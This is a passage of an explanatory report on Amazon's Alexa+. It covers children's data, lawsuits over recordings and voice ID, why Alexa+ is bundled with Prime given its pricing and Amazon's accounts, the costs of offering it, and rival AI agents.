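Amazon uses children's recordings, transcripts and typed requests to train its models, partly so that Alexa can understand children better. It says it does not sell children's personal information. Amazon removes a child's profile after 18 months of inactivity unless the parent opts out.

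In May 2023 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, obtained $25 million from Amazon, according to *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026), which the law firm Loevy filed in a later case. Particle News describes this as a settlement over the storage of children's data.

### Lawsuits over Alexa recordings

*Garner* is the broadest current case over unintended recordings. ConsumerAffairs' *Alexa's alleged secret recordings get parent Amazon in trouble* reported in July 2025 that a judge had allowed tens of millions of Alexa users to sue together. They claimed that Amazon had misled them about what it recorded and kept. The same judge, Robert Lasnik, dismissed that claim on 31 March 2026.

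Lasnik found that Amazon had disclosed false wakes and its long-term storage of recordings. For the motion, he assumed that Amazon had failed to honour some deletion requests and had misled customers by keeping transcripts. The claim still failed because none of the named plaintiffs said they had tried to delete a recording. The ruling therefore does not establish whether Amazon's deletion controls worked.

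Three people who had not registered an Alexa device themselves can continue with individual claims under wiretapping laws. One is a woman in Washington state whose husband had bought and set up the device. Amazon argued that his acceptance of its terms also bound her. Lasnik disagreed, but he limited her state claim to false wakes before the lawsuit began in 2021, because after that she knew about them and kept living with the device. He accepted Amazon's argument against another plaintiff, whose wife had registered a device with his permission, and dismissed that claim. Whether the law protects a partner who never agreed to Amazon's terms may therefore depend on who set up the speaker and what the couple had agreed.

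The plaintiffs asked the judge in April to reinstate the dismissed claim. Amazon opposed the request on 15 May 2026, which is the latest entry in Law360's timeline of the case, *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

A second case, *Wilcosky v. Amazon*, concerns voice ID. Illinois requires companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before they collect biometric data, such as a model of someone's voice. The plaintiffs say Amazon did neither properly, which Amazon denies. In November 2025 a federal court let the case proceed on behalf of roughly 1.2 million people (Varona, 2025, *Amazon Alexa Users Win Cert. Of 1.2M-Member BIPA Class*). In March 2026 an appeals court refused to hear Amazon's challenge to that decision.

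Under the Illinois law, a company can owe $1,000 per violation if it was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. At one violation per person, Amazon could owe between $1.2 billion and $6 billion, though the court has not found it liable for anything. According to Levine (2025), the two sides had not settled by 7 October 2026, when he last updated his page *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*. They were due to enter mediation for a second time on 29 October and report to the court a week later.

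The *Rogers* complaint, filed in Illinois on 12 May 2026, has the most direct connection to Alexa+. It alleges that Amazon used people's voices to train the models behind the new assistant. The plaintiffs also argue that Amazon almost certainly knew about the Illinois law, because its cloud business requires customers to comply with that law when they use certain biometric services.

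## What prices and accounts show about why it is bundled

A standalone Alexa+ subscription costs $19.99 a month, more than Prime itself, which includes Alexa+ along with delivery, video and music. Prime costs US members $14.99 a month, or $139 a year. Amazon's accounts only partly explain these prices, because the company does not report what Alexa+ earns or what it costs to run.

### A subscription few people need

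| US plan | Monthly price | Twelve monthly payments | Price if paid yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ alone | $19.99 | $239.88 | – |
| Prime | $14.99 | $179.88 | $139 |
| Prime for Young Adults | $7.49 | $89.88 | $69 |
| Prime Access | $6.99 | $83.88 | – |

One of the two cheaper memberships is for students and people aged 18 to 24, and the other is for people who receive certain kinds of government assistance. Amazon says both have exactly the same benefits as ordinary Prime, so an eligible student could presumably get Alexa+ and free delivery for well under half the price of Alexa+ alone.

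The standalone subscription costs more than Prime for any length of time. Prime is $5 cheaper for one month and $60 cheaper over a year, or about $101 cheaper for someone who pays annually. Seven months of Alexa+ alone costs more than a year of Prime paid annually. A few people may still prefer the standalone subscription, perhaps because free delivery would tempt them to buy more. Amazon does not publish the number of standalone subscribers, but it is probably small.

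Schoon, in *Amazon's 'Alexa+' is a $20/month upgrade unless you have Prime*, pointed out the oddity when Amazon unveiled the assistant in February 2025. He attributed it to $20 a month being the usual price of an AI subscription. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 at the time, and Google's Gemini Advanced cost $19.99. A year later, GeekWire suggested that the price was meant less to win standalone subscribers than to show Prime members the market value of what they were getting. The two explanations are compatible, since a price close to ChatGPT's makes it easy for members to compare Alexa+ with a paid AI subscription.

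The gap is wider in some other countries. Money Talks News' *Is an Amazon Prime Price Hike Coming?* (2026) gives the new Prime prices in Mexico, and Information Age's *Amazon hikes annual Prime membership from $79 to $99* (2026) gives those in Australia. The table compares them with Amazon's planned Alexa+ prices after Early Access.

| Country | Alexa+ alone for a year | Prime on the annual plan | Alexa+ ÷ Prime |
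|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $239.88 | $139 | 1.7 |
| Australia | A$359.88 | A$99 | 3.6 |
| Mexico | 4,788 pesos | 945 pesos | 5.1 |

Amazon seems to have based the price of Alexa+ on international prices for AI subscriptions, regardless of what Prime costs locally. The list price is therefore a poor guide to what a member gains. Someone who would have bought a $20-a-month assistant saves $240 a year, but someone who would never have paid for one gains only the use they make of it.

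### The Prime fee since Alexa+ arrived

Schoon also thought Amazon might raise the price of Prime, as it had by $20 in 2014, 2018 and 2022. JPMorgan analysts expected the next increase in 2026, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Prime members brace for sticker shock* (2025), but later moved their forecast to 2027. Amazon had announced no US increase by 30 September 2026, so American members have so far had Alexa+ without paying a higher basic fee.

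They have also lost some benefits. Money Talks News' *Prime Still Costs $139. But Here Are 6 Perks Amazon Took Away* (2026) reports that Amazon added advertisements to Prime Video in January 2024 and moved 4K video to a paid add-on in April 2026. The add-on, which also removes the advertisements, costs $45.99 a year. A household that wants the video service it had in 2023 now pays $184.99 a year instead of $139. That household is worse off than before if nobody in it uses a voice assistant.

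Prime fees are rising elsewhere. In Mexico the monthly price is going up by about 30% and the annual price by 5%. In Australia the increase is 30% for monthly members and 25% for annual ones. Amazon justified the Australian increase by the growth of Prime's benefits over the previous six months, but it did not identify a major new service. Alexa+ reached Australia during that period, but it is a weak explanation for the higher fee because it was still in Early Access and therefore also free to people without Prime.

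### Winning and keeping members

Amazon's executives describe the purpose of Alexa+ differently to customers and to investors. At the launch, Panay wrote about technology that does what the customer wants "effortlessly, intuitively and naturally" (Retail TouchPoints, *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free for All Prime Members, Expands Access for Non-Members*, 2025). Rausch told Automated that unlimited access through Prime was a "pretty critical" decision because the best AI tools can cost another $20 or more a month. On the July 2026 earnings call, Jassy said "everywhere Alexa goes, it drives momentum for the business" (Customer Experience Dive). These aims are compatible, but Amazon has published business results only for Jassy's claim, and those results are correlations.

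The best-known figure is that people who have tried Alexa+ join Prime at a nearly 25% higher rate, though this may partly be because people who try it are already more likely to join. Amazon's accounts do not show whether Alexa+ draws people to Prime. Subscription revenue rose 12% to $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Customer Experience Dive. But that total combines Prime fees with separate subscriptions to video, music, audiobooks and e-books, according to TheWrap's *Amazon Ad Revenue Rises 24% to $17.7 Billion in Q3*, so the more expensive video add-on probably contributed to the increase.

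An earlier Prime Day may also have contributed to the double-digit growth in membership that Amazon reported for the second quarter of 2026. Amazon held this annual sale for members in July in 2025 but in June in 2026, at least in most large countries. The sale attracts new members, and Jassy told investors that sign-ups in the three weeks before the 2025 sale had set a record, according to the transcript from MarketBeat (2025). Moving it to June would have brought some sign-ups forward into the second quarter. Walmart's rival programme, Walmart+, also grew by double digits in its second quarter, without Alexa+.

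Keeping existing members could be worth more than attracting new ones, because most of the likely customers have already joined. *JPM flags $3bn Amazon boost from Prime repricing, reiterates Best Idea status* (2025) reports a JPMorgan analyst's estimate that a $20 increase in Prime's annual fee would add about $3 billion a year to US sales, which implies around 150 million paid memberships. If Alexa+ persuaded one member in a hundred to stay for another year, Amazon would keep about $210 million in fees. Amazon does not publish its cancellation rate or a comparison of members who use Alexa+ with those who don't.

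### Shopping and advertising

Prime members also matter to Amazon because of what they buy. Walmart's finance chief, John David Rainey, said Walmart's members spend about four times as much as its other customers. That is partly because heavy shoppers have more reason to join, but the difference helps explain why a retailer might give away an expensive service to keep its members.

Before announcing the higher spending per order with Alexa for Shopping, Amazon (2025) reported that 250 million people had used Rufus that year and that shoppers using it were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. As with the spending figure, people who ask for help may already be more likely to buy. Neither figure measures what Prime members buy through Alexa+ at home, and Amazon does not publish the value of those orders.

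Advertising is another plausible motive, though the evidence for it is less direct. Amazon earned $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $13.7 billion from all its subscriptions combined. *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves* (Rijo, 2026) puts advertising revenue for the 12 months to September at $78 billion. Amazon does not divide this revenue between its shop, other websites and Prime Video, and it gives no figure for advertising through Alexa+.

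An assistant that can detect when a household is planning a birthday party could be very useful to advertisers. Amazon ran Prime Video largely without advertisements for years, then made them the default and began charging members to remove them. Amazon could likewise earn more from Alexa+ after people have got used to it, but the change to Prime Video is not evidence that Amazon plans to do so.

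### Devices and cloud computing

The original Alexa was popular but not an obvious financial success. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents, that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That business includes more than Echo speakers, and the figure predates Alexa+, but it helps explain why Amazon needed the new assistant to earn money in some way.

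Outsiders cannot tell whether the position has improved. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $8.7 billion for North America, $1.6 billion for its international business and $17.8 billion for AWS, but did not report devices separately. Rausch said that Amazon had sold over half a billion devices with Alexa, but he gave no recent sales or profit figures.

Alexa+ could increase device sales by giving people a reason to replace an old Echo. Rausch said that longer conversations require better microphones and noise reduction, which would make newer models more attractive, though possibly more expensive to build. But Amazon now also offers the assistant on phones, computers and televisions that people already own, which it probably would not do if it mainly wanted to sell speakers.

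The cloud business benefits more indirectly. Alexa+ uses models from several companies through Bedrock, and Rausch referred listeners to the Bedrock page to see which ones. Amazon also promotes this multi-model approach to business customers. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports Jassy's prediction that most customers will use several models and that Bedrock could become as large as EC2, the core AWS service for renting computing power. A household assistant used by tens of millions of people demonstrates that approach well.

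There is no sign that Alexa+ has brought in much business. The number of tokens Bedrock processes grew nearly 17-fold in a year, but Amazon attributes none of that growth to Alexa+, and the boom in business use of AI is enough to explain it.

### What the free benefit costs Amazon

An extra member who watches a film costs Amazon very little, whereas every conversation with Alexa+ uses computing power. Unlimited use of Alexa+ therefore costs more to offer than unlimited access to a film library. Amazon's cash flow after investment was negative by $42.4 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, mainly because of spending on AI. Amazon doesn't say how much of that spending was for Alexa+, but most of it was presumably for AWS customers.

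Alexa+ could be a bargain or a serious expense for Amazon, depending on the cost per user, which only Amazon knows. Suppose that 20 million people use Alexa+ and that each costs Amazon $1 a month. The annual cost would be $240 million, slightly more than the $210 million in fees from keeping one member in a hundred. At 25 cents a month, Amazon would come out well ahead on those fees alone. At $4, it would need substantial extra shopping or advertising revenue to cover the cost. These costs per user are invented, but the difference they make helps explain Amazon's interest in cheaper models.

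### Whether the bundle is good for customers

The strongest argument for the bundle is that it gives Prime members a full AI assistant with no usage limit and no second subscription. As Rausch puts it, members "don't run out of tokens". The bundle is most valuable to families who would use an assistant every day but would not pay $240 a year for one. It is less valuable to people who use AI for work. GeekWire's reporter found at the US release that Alexa.com accepted only one document at a time, while other chatbots could take several.

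Whether members gain in the long run depends on the fee. Economists have long known that a seller can earn more from a bundle when customers value its parts differently. Suppose there are two customers, and each would pay these amounts for a year:

| Invented example | Delivery | Assistant | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First customer | $130 | $20 | $150 |
| Second customer | $90 | $60 | $150 |

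If the company sells the two services separately, it earns the most, $240, by charging $90 for delivery, which both customers buy, and $60 for the assistant, which only the second buys. If it sells only the bundle, it can charge $150 and earn $300. The second customer pays the same as before. The first pays $60 more for an assistant worth only $20 to them. But if the company added the assistant and left the price at $90, both customers would gain.

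American Prime members have so far received Alexa+ without an increase in their basic fee, but they have reason to be wary. When Amazon last raised the fee, in 2022, it cited "the continued expansion of Prime member benefits" along with wages and transport costs, according to WRVO's *Amazon raises price of annual Prime membership to $139* (2022). If Amazon gives the same reason next time, members who never use Alexa+ will be helping to pay for it, since they cannot buy Prime without it at a lower price.

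The defence of the bundle also depends on members having chosen Prime freely. In 2025 Amazon took a $2.5 billion charge for a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which had accused it of using deceptive methods to enrol people in Prime. The case was not about Alexa+, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating every membership as a sign of satisfaction.

Another objection is that an assistant owned by a shop may favour that shop. At launch, Alexa+ could order groceries from Amazon Fresh and Whole Foods, both owned by Amazon, and takeaways from two outside companies, Grubhub and Uber Eats. Amazon has an incentive to keep purchases in its own shop, though this need not mean worse deals. Jassy has cited research by Profitero that found Amazon's prices to be the lowest of any US retailer for eight years in a row. Even if Amazon is cheaper on average, Alexa+ could still make a poor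 recommendation for a particular product. One way to test this would be to ask Alexa+ for a hundred common products and check how often another shop sold the same item for less.

The bundle also makes it harder for companies that sell only an assistant to compete, because they charge $20 while Prime members pay nothing extra for Alexa+. Even so, it has not shut rivals out, and far more people regularly use ChatGPT than any bundle can explain. US regulators have a broader antitrust case against Amazon, with a trial due in March 2027. The Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, considers the case weak but lists a court-ordered change to Prime among the risks for shareholders. It warns that such a change could loosen Amazon's hold on the sellers who use its shop, but a remedy of that kind might not affect Alexa+.

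### What rivals offer

The closest competitor on price is OpenAI. On 2 December 2026 it opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, Fortune reported. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts users connect. They can do some of the errands Amazon advertises for Alexa+, but they don't come with a delivery service or the connections to household devices that Alexa has built up over a decade. The OpenAI subscription costs $240 a year, about $100 more than Prime's annual plan.

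Meta's agent, Muse, has grown quickly without a membership program like Prime. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Some account holders may not use Muse regularly, but the figure suggests that a company with a large existing audience can compete with Amazon's bundle.

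Google and Apple also bundle an assistant with their phones and speakers, so customers pay for it partly through the hardware. Google's paid Gemini plan included two terabytes of online storage when Schoon compared prices in February 2025. Both companies can reach people through their phones, where Amazon is weaker, but Amazon has the advantage in homes that already have an Echo.

Someone who already subscribes to ChatGPT gets Dots at no extra charge, just as a Prime member gets Alexa+. For someone with both subscriptions, Alexa+ saves money only if it is good enough to let them cancel ChatGPT.
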